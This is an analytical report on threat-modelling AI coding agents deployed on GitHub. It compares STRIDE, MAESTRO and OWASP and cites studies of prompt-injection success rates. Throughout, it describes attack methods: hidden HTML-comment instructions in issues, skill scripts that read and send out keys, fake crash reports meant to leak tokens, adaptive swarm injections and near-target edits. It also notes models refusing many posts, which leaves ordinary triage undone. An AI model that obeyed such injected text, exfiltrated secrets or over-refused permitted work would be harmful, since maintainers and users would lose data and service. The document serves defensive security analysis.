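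Suppose the maintainer keeps both secrets and instead adds a check that blocks any tool call that would send a secret out. Even a perfect check would not control the skill's script. The model proposes one permitted command, which starts the script, and the script can then read the key and contact an outside address without making another tool call. All six paths that begin with the skill (1 × 2 × 3) stay open. Others may too, because a README can lead the agent to run a downloaded program in the same way.

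*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of large AI developers), similarly treats a compromised tool as both a source of malicious code and a route for prompt injection. Limits on the script have to come from the operating system or a sandbox, which can block its access to files and the network regardless of what started it.

### Testing the cuts

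The maintainer can test most of these cuts without having to trick a model. Working from the agent's environment, the maintainer tries to open the private repository with the agent's token, looks for the CI credential, and runs the skill's script while recording its network traffic. The maintainer can also submit a test change that prints the credential during a build, to see whether the CI system still supplies it. If any of these attempts succeeds, the corresponding cut has failed, even if the model resists hostile text well.

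Controls that depend on the model's behaviour need a second kind of test. The maintainer plants a harmless instruction at each entry point, leaves a fake key where the real one used to be, and checks comments, requests and pushes for signs of either. One test should span two sessions, with the instruction planted in the first and an unrelated task in the second, to cover the route through memory.

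Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, give useful rules for such tests. Testers should state each scenario's starting conditions, the effect they are looking for and when to stop. They should judge the result from network records and file changes, never from the agent's own account. Because a model's output varies, they should repeat each attack and preferably count it as successful if any attempt works.

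The maintainer should also run the ordinary task after each cut, because people will probably soon turn off a sandbox that stops the agent from building the documentation.

### What other methods add

Several published methods can guide parts of this analysis. Chen and colleagues describe seven boundaries where trust changes, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five typical attack paths. For ordinary software, many analysts draw a data-flow diagram and check it against STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, presents MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into layers. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats with possible countermeasures.

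| Method | What it makes visible | What it leaves to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Seven boundaries | Places where trust changes, including memory and the supply chain | Which secrets an attacker can reach after crossing them |
| Five attack paths | The order of steps from hostile input to harm | Code that acts without involving the model |
| Data-flow diagram with STRIDE | Each process, store, flow and outside party | Harm from several permitted actions together |
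| MAESTRO | Layers that a team may forget, such as monitoring and infrastructure | The particular routes through one deployment |
| OWASP's threats | Known ways for agents to fail | Where each threat arises in a given system |

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. With STRIDE, the analyst checks these elements for spoofing (false identity), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. This would work well for finding a badly protected token in the maintainer's deployment. It is less suited to finding a leak from the private repository to a public comment, because the agent reads the file with a valid token and posts the comment from the right account. A skilled analyst could still find that leak from the diagram, but checking the elements one by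 one doesn't lead to it.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, argues that STRIDE cannot follow a threat through memory, planning and tools. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds AI-specific threats to STRIDE and uses models to analyse the diagrams automatically. Schneider keeps STRIDE for individual components and adds an analysis of how an attack moves between inputs, planning, tools, memory and other agents. This combination seems right, since the maintainer's deployment can contain both faults within a component and faults that let an attack move between components.

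The skill's script is a good test of the methods made for agents. One of the boundaries that Chen and colleagues list is between the running tool and the host computer, which gives an analyst a reason to ask what the script can do once it has started.

The five attack paths are less helpful here because none of them quite describes a script that reads a key and sends it out directly, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun include malicious plugins among their threats. The paths run from a user's prompt to a tool, from outside content through the model to a tool, from one tool to another, from a poisoned document collection to an answer, and from one agent to the next.

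Their measure of "privilege escalation distance" would reveal the script, however. It is the fewest steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action. An issue needs two steps to cause a push, one to the model and one from the model to the tool, while the script can make a network request in one. The measure normally weights every step equally, so a weak text filter can add as much distance as a strict sandbox. That makes it more useful for finding short routes than for scoring a deployment's safety.

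MAESTRO's original seven layers, as the software company IriusRisk lists them, cover foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider agent ecosystem. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for public review in June, has ten layers, some of which, such as identity management, cut across the others. The layers help a team notice a component it has overlooked, such as the monitoring system. But they only classify components, so the maintainer still has to work out that a particular issue can reach a particular key.

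In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) proves that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another, which is a formal reason to examine every layer. The proof assumes that the layers do not overlap. Real attacks often cross layers, so a network monitor may catch a leak whether it began in a skill or an issue.

Chu also sorts attacks by how long they take to unfold, from a single model call to several sessions, which is a useful reminder to draw the arrows through memory. The survey covered 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, a gap that *MemoryDojo* has since begun to fill. Chu classified the papers alone, so the survey's counts are uncertain.

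OWASP's guide is probably the easiest place to start. Its six questions are whether an agent plans its own steps, relies on memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs people to take part, and works with other agents. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats. OWASP chose not to follow a set method, partly because methods can deter newcomers, and advises organisations to choose one that suits them. The guide warns that an agent can chain tools in ways that get round each tool's restrictions, but readers have to find these chains themselves. Schneider makes the same complaint about OWASP's shorter list of ten risks for agents, calling it "a checklist with no map" unless the analyst also divides the system into zones.

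### Who has to supply the facts

No single party knows enough to complete the maintainer's table. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among model developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties whose services the agent uses, and users. It recommends fitting guidance to what each one controls. For the maintainer's deployment, they would need to supply the following facts:

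- The model's developer can report how often planted instructions succeed against the current model, and under what test conditions.
- The harness's maker knows which role it gives to tool output, what it reloads from memory, and whether a skill's script runs inside the sandbox.
- The authors of servers and skills know which files and addresses their code uses, and who can write the data it returns.
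- GitHub can explain who may open an issue and what a given token covers.
- The deployer knows which tokens, keys and network rules are in place. In a company, this may be a security team, but here it is the maintainer.
- The user knows what the task requires, and therefore which access the agent can do without.

The Forum represents large AI developers, which benefit from an arrangement that makes deployers and users responsible for part of the risk. Still, some division of responsibility is unavoidable, because the model's developer cannot know that one maintainer keeps a publishing key next to the agent, and the maintainer cannot retrain the model. But only the deployer can put all the facts together, and a volunteer who runs a small project may lack the time or knowledge to do it. Safe defaults from the harness's maker would help such a person more than a longer list of duties.

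Some facts will be missing or wrong, since many skills can do more than their descriptions indicate. The safest rule is to count a connection as present until somebody shows it is absent. If the skill's author doesn't say whether the script uses the network, the maintainer includes that path, then reads the script or blocks its network access. This rule overcounts paths, but an unnecessary block is usually easier to correct than a leaked key.

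### When parts change after the review

A path count describes the deployment only on the day of the review. If a colleague later gives the agent a broader token for another task, the agent regains access to the private repository, which restores 12 leakage paths. A new version of the skill may contact a new address, and a tool's description may change after approval. A model update can change how often hostile text succeeds without changing any arrows in the drawing.

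Chen and colleagues treat deployment and operation as separate stages because a skill installed once may keep running for many sessions while permissions and policies change. None of the ten agent security benchmarks they examined tested what happens when an operator withdraws a permission. The maintainer can test this by revoking the token during a session and trying to use it again.

After a change, the maintainer only has to repeat the parts of the analysis it affects. If the change adds a tool or skill, the maintainer adds a row to the table and searches for paths through the new tool or skill. For a new token, the maintainer reviews authority again, and for a new model, reruns the tests that depend on model behaviour. The agent should not be able to approve any of these changes, because an issue could then lead it to widen its own access.

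Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, observe that many agents are already in production but their threat models are not, and make threat modelling part of the pipeline that builds and releases the software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise recommend running security tests automatically as models, prompts and policies change. They suggest, for example, stopping a release if the rate of unsafe actions rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack. Detecting so small a rise takes many tests. If an agent fails about 5 of 100 tests, chance alone will often change the count by two or three failures, so a maintainer running 100 tests per attack type would stop some harmless releases and let some less safe ones through.

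### Whether such analyses find more faults

There is little direct evidence that these methods find more faults than a simpler review. Even for ordinary software, Scandariato and others found in an earlier study that STRIDE took a fair amount of time and that analysts missed threats.

The closest study of systems that use language models is *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI to a small company's system, which reads customers' emails and produces market reports. They examined the parts that used language models and the data flowing in and out, and compared the threats they found with each method to OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications.

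One of the ten risks did not apply to the system. Of the other nine, one method covered three and the other two covered four each. Two methods covered prompt injection, but none covered supply-chain weaknesses or excessive agency. In the maintainer's deployment, those gaps would mean missing the stranger's skill and the unnecessary access to the private repository.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They gave the highest ratings to ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software. One participant wrote that the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. This suggests that a structured method can help a team find threats it would otherwise miss, but the participants had not used the methods themselves.

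The study also covered only one system, and the researchers counted categories of risk rather than confirmed faults. They selected the methods from a literature search in June 2025 and did not test MAESTRO or OWASP's guide for agents. The results are fairly good evidence that a method with "AI" in its description may still omit much of the trust chain, but they do not show how well a whole-path analysis would do.

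Zha and colleagues' scanner gives some indirect support, because it found harmful tool chains that scanners examining one tool at a time had missed. But it searched automatically and only within single servers, so a person diagramming a whole deployment may do better or worse.

A proper test would give several teams the same deployment, with faults the researchers had planted and confirmed in advance. Given equal time, some teams would examine only the model's response to hostile input, some would use STRIDE, and some would trace whole paths. The researchers would then count each team's confirmed faults, its false alarms, and the proposed cuts that stopped the attacks without preventing the ordinary task.

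## Whether a threat model of the model alone is enough

Until somebody runs such a test, the case against a model-only threat model rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Models sometimes follow injected text.
2. When a model does so, the damage depends on authority outside the model.
3. Some attacks never pass through the model's judgement.
4. Some harms involve no forbidden tool call.

If models stopped following injected text altogether, the authority they hold would matter much less, but attacks that bypass the model would work as before.

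### Models sometimes follow injected text

The best evidence against this premise comes from the GitHub census. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks they had found in issues and pull requests against five models. Each model received the post as an agent would, with a short system prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. It could ask to run a shell command, read a file, add a label or post a comment, but the tools were simulated, so nothing ran. The researchers repeated every case with the hidden comments removed. They counted an attack as successful only if the model followed the hidden instructions and did not take the same action without them.

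Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Terra never complied. GPT-5.6-Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with 8 of the 43 attacks, or 19 per cent. These were 4 of the 8 attempts to forge a verdict and 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets.

Advocates of model-only analysis can fairly conclude that a project should choose a stronger model and worry less about the rest of the system. For hidden text in issues, that may be good enough for most projects, because at the census's average rate, a project that receives 1,000 posts a year has about a 0.03 per cent chance of receiving one of these attacks that year.

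The replay is weaker evidence about well-known projects. Each model gave only one response, so the researchers judged longer attacks by their first step. Their system prompts also approximated the real ones. Small, fast models are a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. Most importantly, nobody reworked the attackers' texts after a model refused.

Google's own results for prewritten attacks look similar. The Gray Swan arena is a public competition in which people write injections against leading models. Attacks transferred from the arena succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which cites Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4.

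Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested an attacker that adapts. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for its user's task and other, unrelated tools. The attacker controls part of a tool response and succeeds if the agent's next step is a specific call to an unrelated tool. In one scenario, the user is booking a tutor and the attacker wants the agent to record blood pressure readings. Sixteen attacking agents searched for text that would trigger the call. Each could try 20 versions on the target, and they shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts.

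When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, attacks succeeded in 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 per cent within 320. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in almost every scenario for 150 attempts. An unchanged model can therefore become less safe as attackers get better models.

These rates probably overstate the danger of theft in a real deployment. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's defences outside the model. They also chose goals that were harmless in themselves, to test whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, so being good at spotting malicious requests gave a model little protection. They note that an attacker can build a harmful action from harmless-looking steps. In a smaller test with the outer defences on, their method succeeded against an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 6 of 80 scenarios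 within 25 attempts.

An attacker may need fewer attempts if the attack's goal resembles what the user asked for. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, call this kind of attack near-target injection. In one banking task, the user asks for a recurring payment of 50. The ordinary benchmark attack tries to change the user's password, while a near-target attack tries to make the payment start a day late. The researchers tried three fixed attack texts per case on each of seven models and counted the attack as successful if any of the three worked.

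| Test | Attempts per case | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay by Nakibly and Babo | 1, fixed text | Four of the five models | 0% |
| The same | 1, fixed text | GPT-5.6-Luna | 19% |
| AgentDojo tasks, unrelated goals, by Gong and colleagues | 3, fixed texts | Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% |
| AgentDojo tasks, near-target errors | 3, fixed texts | Claude Opus 5 | 7.5% |
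| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4% |
| Agent swarm by Kurakin and colleagues | Up to 150, adaptive | Gemini 4 Argon | 13% |
| | Up to 320, adaptive | Gemini 4 Argon | 34% |
| | Up to 150, adaptive | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95–99% |

The AgentDojo comparison is slightly uneven because Gong and colleagues checked which tool call the agent made for near-target attacks, but used the benchmark's own check of the result for unrelated goals. The gap is also large in their language tasks, such as answering a question from a document, where they used one model to judge all the attacks. In those tasks, the success rate rose from 2.4 per cent for unrelated goals to 19.2 per cent for near-target goals with Claude Opus 5, and from 0.4 to 33.0 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Near-target attacks succeeded less often when the researchers classed the goal as harmful rather than merely incorrect, at 4.1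 and 13.9 per cent respectively.

A success rate therefore means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and what the goal was. Taking these into account, the premise holds for every model in these studies that faced either an adaptive attacker or near-target goals.

### What repeated attempts add

Gemini CLI's repository received four of the 43 attacks. If each had a 19 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

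1 − (1 − 0.19)⁴ ≈ 0.57, or about 57 per cent.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The 19 per cent is an average over many kinds of attack on one small OpenAI model, and the replay included no Gemini model, though a Google project presumably uses one. The average also fits these four attacks badly, because two tried to forge a verdict and two tried to steal secrets. With the replay's separate rates for those goals, 4 in 8 and 4 in 19, the calculation would give about 84 per cent. But neither of the thefts attempted on Gemini CLI is among the four that Nakibly and Babo identify as having worked on GPT-5.6-Luna.

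As with hostile text in memory, the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the same agent, with the same system prompt, would probably read all four posts. Two of the attacks also arrived on the same day, in consecutive issues. If all four always succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 19 per cent. However, the project may have received more than four attacks, because the census counted only hidden text.

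The 57 per cent therefore illustrates how a rate that looks tolerable for one attack can become uncomfortable for a project that attracts several. It is not a forecast for Gemini CLI. The same problem applies to the stronger models. If the 43 attacks were a random sample, a model that resisted all of them could still have a true failure rate of almost 7 per cent. At that rate, at least one of four independent attacks would succeed about a quarter of the time.

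### The damage depends on authority outside the model

In four of its eight failures, GPT-5.6-Luna applied labels that the attacker wanted. In the other four, it requested commands, some of which would have sent details of the build environment to an outside address. An agent without a shell could not have run those commands, no matter how easily the model was misled.

Even a label can do harm, depending on how it is used. A wrong label does little damage if a maintainer goes on to read the issue, but if a workflow treats the label as permission to continue, the attacker has passed a security check. Nakibly and Babo recommend that a model's verdict alone should never be enough to pass such a check.

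A better model protects every deployment at once, whereas somebody has to narrow each deployment's permissions separately, and many people will do it badly or not at all. This is a good reason for developers to keep improving their models. But permissions also matter, because the expected loss from an attack is roughly the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the damage it can then do. Halving the success rate only halves the loss, while removing an access token eliminates all the loss that depended on it, including from future attackers.

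The objection is stronger when the agent needs the authority to do its task. An agent that labels issues doesn't need a token that can push code, but an agent that updates documentation has to change files. Security for such an agent depends mostly on the model's resistance to manipulation and on the review of its changes.

### Some attacks never pass through the model's judgement

On 1 September 2026, somebody used GitHub posts to attack projects, whether or not the projects had an AI agent. The company Radware counted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, each with a shell command inside a hidden HTML comment. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises the findings from a report in The Register. Jornal 24 Horas (2026), in *Ataques em massa miram repositórios no GitHub*, reports that 67 of the posts appeared within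 43 minutes.

The targets were workflows in GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automated jobs when, for example, somebody opens an issue. A workflow's author may write a shell script with a placeholder for the issue's text. GitHub fills in the placeholder before the shell starts, so the shell receives one script and may run part of a stranger's text as a command. This is much the same fault as SQL injection, and no language model is involved. The attack works only if a workflow pastes the text into shell code in this way. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases, but could not determine whether they had altered any code.

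Neither a perfectly resistant model nor a filter in front of it would have helped these workflows. Removing HTML comments before the agent reads an issue stopped every successful attack in the replay, but a workflow script that takes the issue's text from GitHub still receives the comments.

An earlier campaign tried both kinds of attack. In late February and early March 2026, an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for insecure workflows. InfoQ (2026) reports that it put commands in a branch name at Microsoft and in file names at the monitoring company Datadog. At Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, the attacker used a stolen token to push changes and delete 178 releases. According to the security company StepSecurity, the bot also tried to manipulate an AI code reviewer into committing malicious code. A summary on daily.dev says that Claude detected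 this attempt immediately, but that the bot ran code at five of its seven targets. A test of the model alone would have recorded one attempted injection and no failure.

*Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) describes a program that spread through stolen tokens, ran in more than 1,800 repositories and collected secrets from their build systems. Trust chains that do include an agent have similar gaps, as Plugin4Shell and postmark-mcp showed.

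There is good support for the view that ordinary software security already covers all these risks. An advisory published by Openwall (2026) attributes the hackerbot-claw compromises to common misconfigurations, such as running untrusted code from a pull request in a privileged workflow. Datadog writes that the campaign validated its existing controls, although the company also hardened its systems afterwards. InfoQ reports emergency fixes within nine hours.

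The reply is right about these faults, but it doesn't justify analysing the model alone, because it depends on somebody examining the rest of the system. A threat model of the whole path can use ordinary methods for the ordinary parts.

One team may still test the model and another check the workflows while nobody examines how they interact. The attempt to steal Gemini CLI's access token through a fake crash report depended on both the model and the workflow, because a later workflow step had to print or post what the agent had stored. Testing the model could show that the agent obeys, but not whether the token gets out. Someone checking the workflow would find a step that publishes the agent's normal output, which may be what the step is meant to do.

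### Some harms involve no forbidden tool call

In another version of the banking attack tested by Gong and colleagues, the agent schedules a payment to the right account, but for 51 instead of 50. In a coding task, the attacker tries to get a model to switch off a security check in a line of code it was already going to write. A permission system would allow both actions, because each uses a tool that the user's task also needs.

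These are partly failures of the model, so a thorough test of the model, such as the near-target study, would find some of them. This premise therefore counts against an analysis of permissions alone as much as against an analysis of the model alone.

Testing whether the model follows malicious input would not reveal harms that involve no such input, such as coding agents exposing internal images on GitHub. It also might not reveal cases where the model reads no hostile instruction but reaches the wrong conclusion. For instance, an agent that reviews research papers may rate a paper more favourably because it contains the claim that it is the best work in its field.

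### Four integrity properties

In a May 2026 position paper, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues try to define what a secure agent would have to achieve along the whole path. They compare an agent to a compiler, which is correct if the program it produces behaves as the source code prescribes. An agent should similarly turn the user's intent into actions that preserve it. They identify two things that can prevent this, untrusted data and untrusted tools, and derive four properties from them.

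| Property | What it requires | A violation in the maintainer's deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | The agent pushes a change because an issue contains an order to do so |
| Data Flow Integrity | Data in a tool call goes only where its source permits | A public comment contains a paragraph from the private repository |
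| Judgment Integrity | Irrelevant text does not change the agent's decisions | The agent rates a trivial fault as urgent because the issue praises its own importance |
| Tool Integrity | Each component does only what it declares | The documentation skill's script secretly reads the publishing key |

An agent has "intent-to-execution integrity" if all four properties hold at once. Instruction Integrity allows a user to delegate, for example by asking the agent to follow a recipe. That request authorises actions that come from the recipe, within the scope of the delegation.

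Judgment Integrity is the only one with a formula. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data the agent has to read, and J(q, d) the decision it reaches. Let δ be text that an attacker adds to the data, written d ⊕ δ. The text is irrelevant to the task if a correct reasoner would give the same answer with or without it. The property requires that, for every such δ,

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

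Suppose the maintainer's agent rates an issue about a spelling mistake as minor. The rating should stay the same if somebody adds a sentence saying that all the leading developers consider the issue critical, but it may change if somebody adds evidence that the mistake breaks an installation command, because a correct reasoner would change it too.

The formula requires consistency but not accuracy. An agent that rated every issue as minor would satisfy it. The formula also treats J as having one fixed outcome, although a model may answer the same question differently on two runs. A practical test would have to compare how often each rating occurs with and without the added text. Somebody also has to know the correct answer to decide which additions are irrelevant.

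Qu and colleagues expect the objection that Judgment Integrity is too vague, and answer that it at least identifies a gap in current defences. Judgment Integrity is the hardest of the four to enforce, because a system can stop untrusted text from influencing which tools it chooses, but not from influencing a judgement that depends on that text. They also accept that meeting all four is an ideal no current system achieves.

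### What existing defences cover

The researchers rated 11 defences on each property. A "full" rating means a provable guarantee, and "partial" means a relevant mechanism that an attacker could bypass.

| Defence | Method | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Detect and remove injected text | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield | Checks whether each call serves the user's goal | Partial | Partial | None | None |
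| Progent | Applies written rules to tool calls | Partial | Guaranteed only for what the rules specify | None | None |
| CaMeL | Plans before reading untrusted data, and tracks provenance | Full | Full | None | None |
| DRIFT | Compares actions with a plan and masks conflicting instructions | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| NemoClaw | Sandboxes OpenClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Checks actions and replaces unsafe skills | Partial | None | None | Partial |
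| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | Combine several of these mechanisms | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The ratings are based on reading the designs, not attacking the systems, so "partial" can cover both a strong filter and a weak one. CaMeL's two full ratings also assume that the tools are not malicious. If CaMeL approved an email to the right person and passed it to postmark-mcp, postmark-mcp would still send the hidden copy.

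Adding a sandbox to CaMeL would provide partial Tool Integrity but would still not protect the agent's judgement. The three systems rated partial in every category offer broader protection but no guarantees. Qu and colleagues conclude that a defence has to protect both the choice of a tool call and its execution, because a correctly chosen call can invoke a malicious skill, and the agent can call a well-confined skill for the wrong reason.

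### Whether the four properties are jointly sufficient

Qu and colleagues argue that four integrity properties are enough because together they protect every step an agent takes. At each step, an agent reasons, prepares a tool call or runs a component. Judgment Integrity protects the reasoning, Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity protect the choice of call and its arguments, and Tool Integrity protects the execution.

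This works only if each property rules out every way its step can go wrong, and false evidence is a difficult case. Suppose an attacker falsely reports that the project's download address has changed and includes a convincing fake error message. The maintainer has asked the agent to update the documentation in line with recent issues, so the agent replaces the address. It follows the maintainer's instruction, reveals no secret and uses uncompromised tools. The fake message is relevant to the decision, so the formula allows it to change the outcome. All four properties hold, but the documentation now sends readers to the attacker's site.

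Judgment Integrity is either too weak to prevent this harm or too strong for any agent to satisfy. Qu and colleagues could reply that a correct reasoner would have ignored the message, because the true address never changed. That standard would require the agent to detect every convincing lie, including lies that nothing in its data could expose.

Openly declared harm is another gap. Tool Integrity compares a component's behaviour with its description, so a skill can copy every file to its author's server and still pass, as long as its author documents this. Data Flow Integrity would stop this only if the policy also covered what the skill does with a file after receiving it.

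The properties also cover only the agent's own steps. They do not cover the workflows in the September campaign, which had no agent, and it is unclear whether they cover a CI system that later runs code the agent has pushed. They are very useful as a checklist, since a failure of any one can cause serious harm. But the claim that they are jointly sufficient is too strong unless their definitions are broadened to include cases like these, which would make the claim close to true by definition.

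### What a path analysis misses without measurements of the model

Switching to a different model doesn't change the diagram of a deployment, but it can change the risk greatly. In the swarm experiment, attackers succeeded within 150 attempts in 13 per cent of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon and in 99 per cent against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A maintainer might choose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to save money.

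Measurements also help rank the paths that stay open after the maintainer removes both secrets. The near-target results suggest that a slightly wrong installation step is easier to induce than an action unrelated to the documentation. The maintainer should therefore spend more time reviewing small, plausible edits than they would based on the path count alone.

A search for leaks can also miss an agent that stops working. In the replay, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 posts, compared with 6 when the hidden text was absent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer to 16, compared with 4. These refusals blocked the attacks but left the posts unsorted. An outsider who can comment on other people's issues might use hidden text to keep an agent from handling them. Testing whether this works would require a run with the actual model.

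Such runs can be simple. The maintainer could take 50 old issues with known priorities, add an irrelevant boast to a copy of each, and have the agent rate the priority of both versions several times. Consistent changes in the ratings would indicate a weakness that a list of permissions could not show. When testing planted instructions, the maintainer should record the model and its settings, the number of attempts, whether the attacker could adapt, and which defences were on. Without those details, nobody can tell whether a later change in the attack success rate comes from the model, the attacker or the test.
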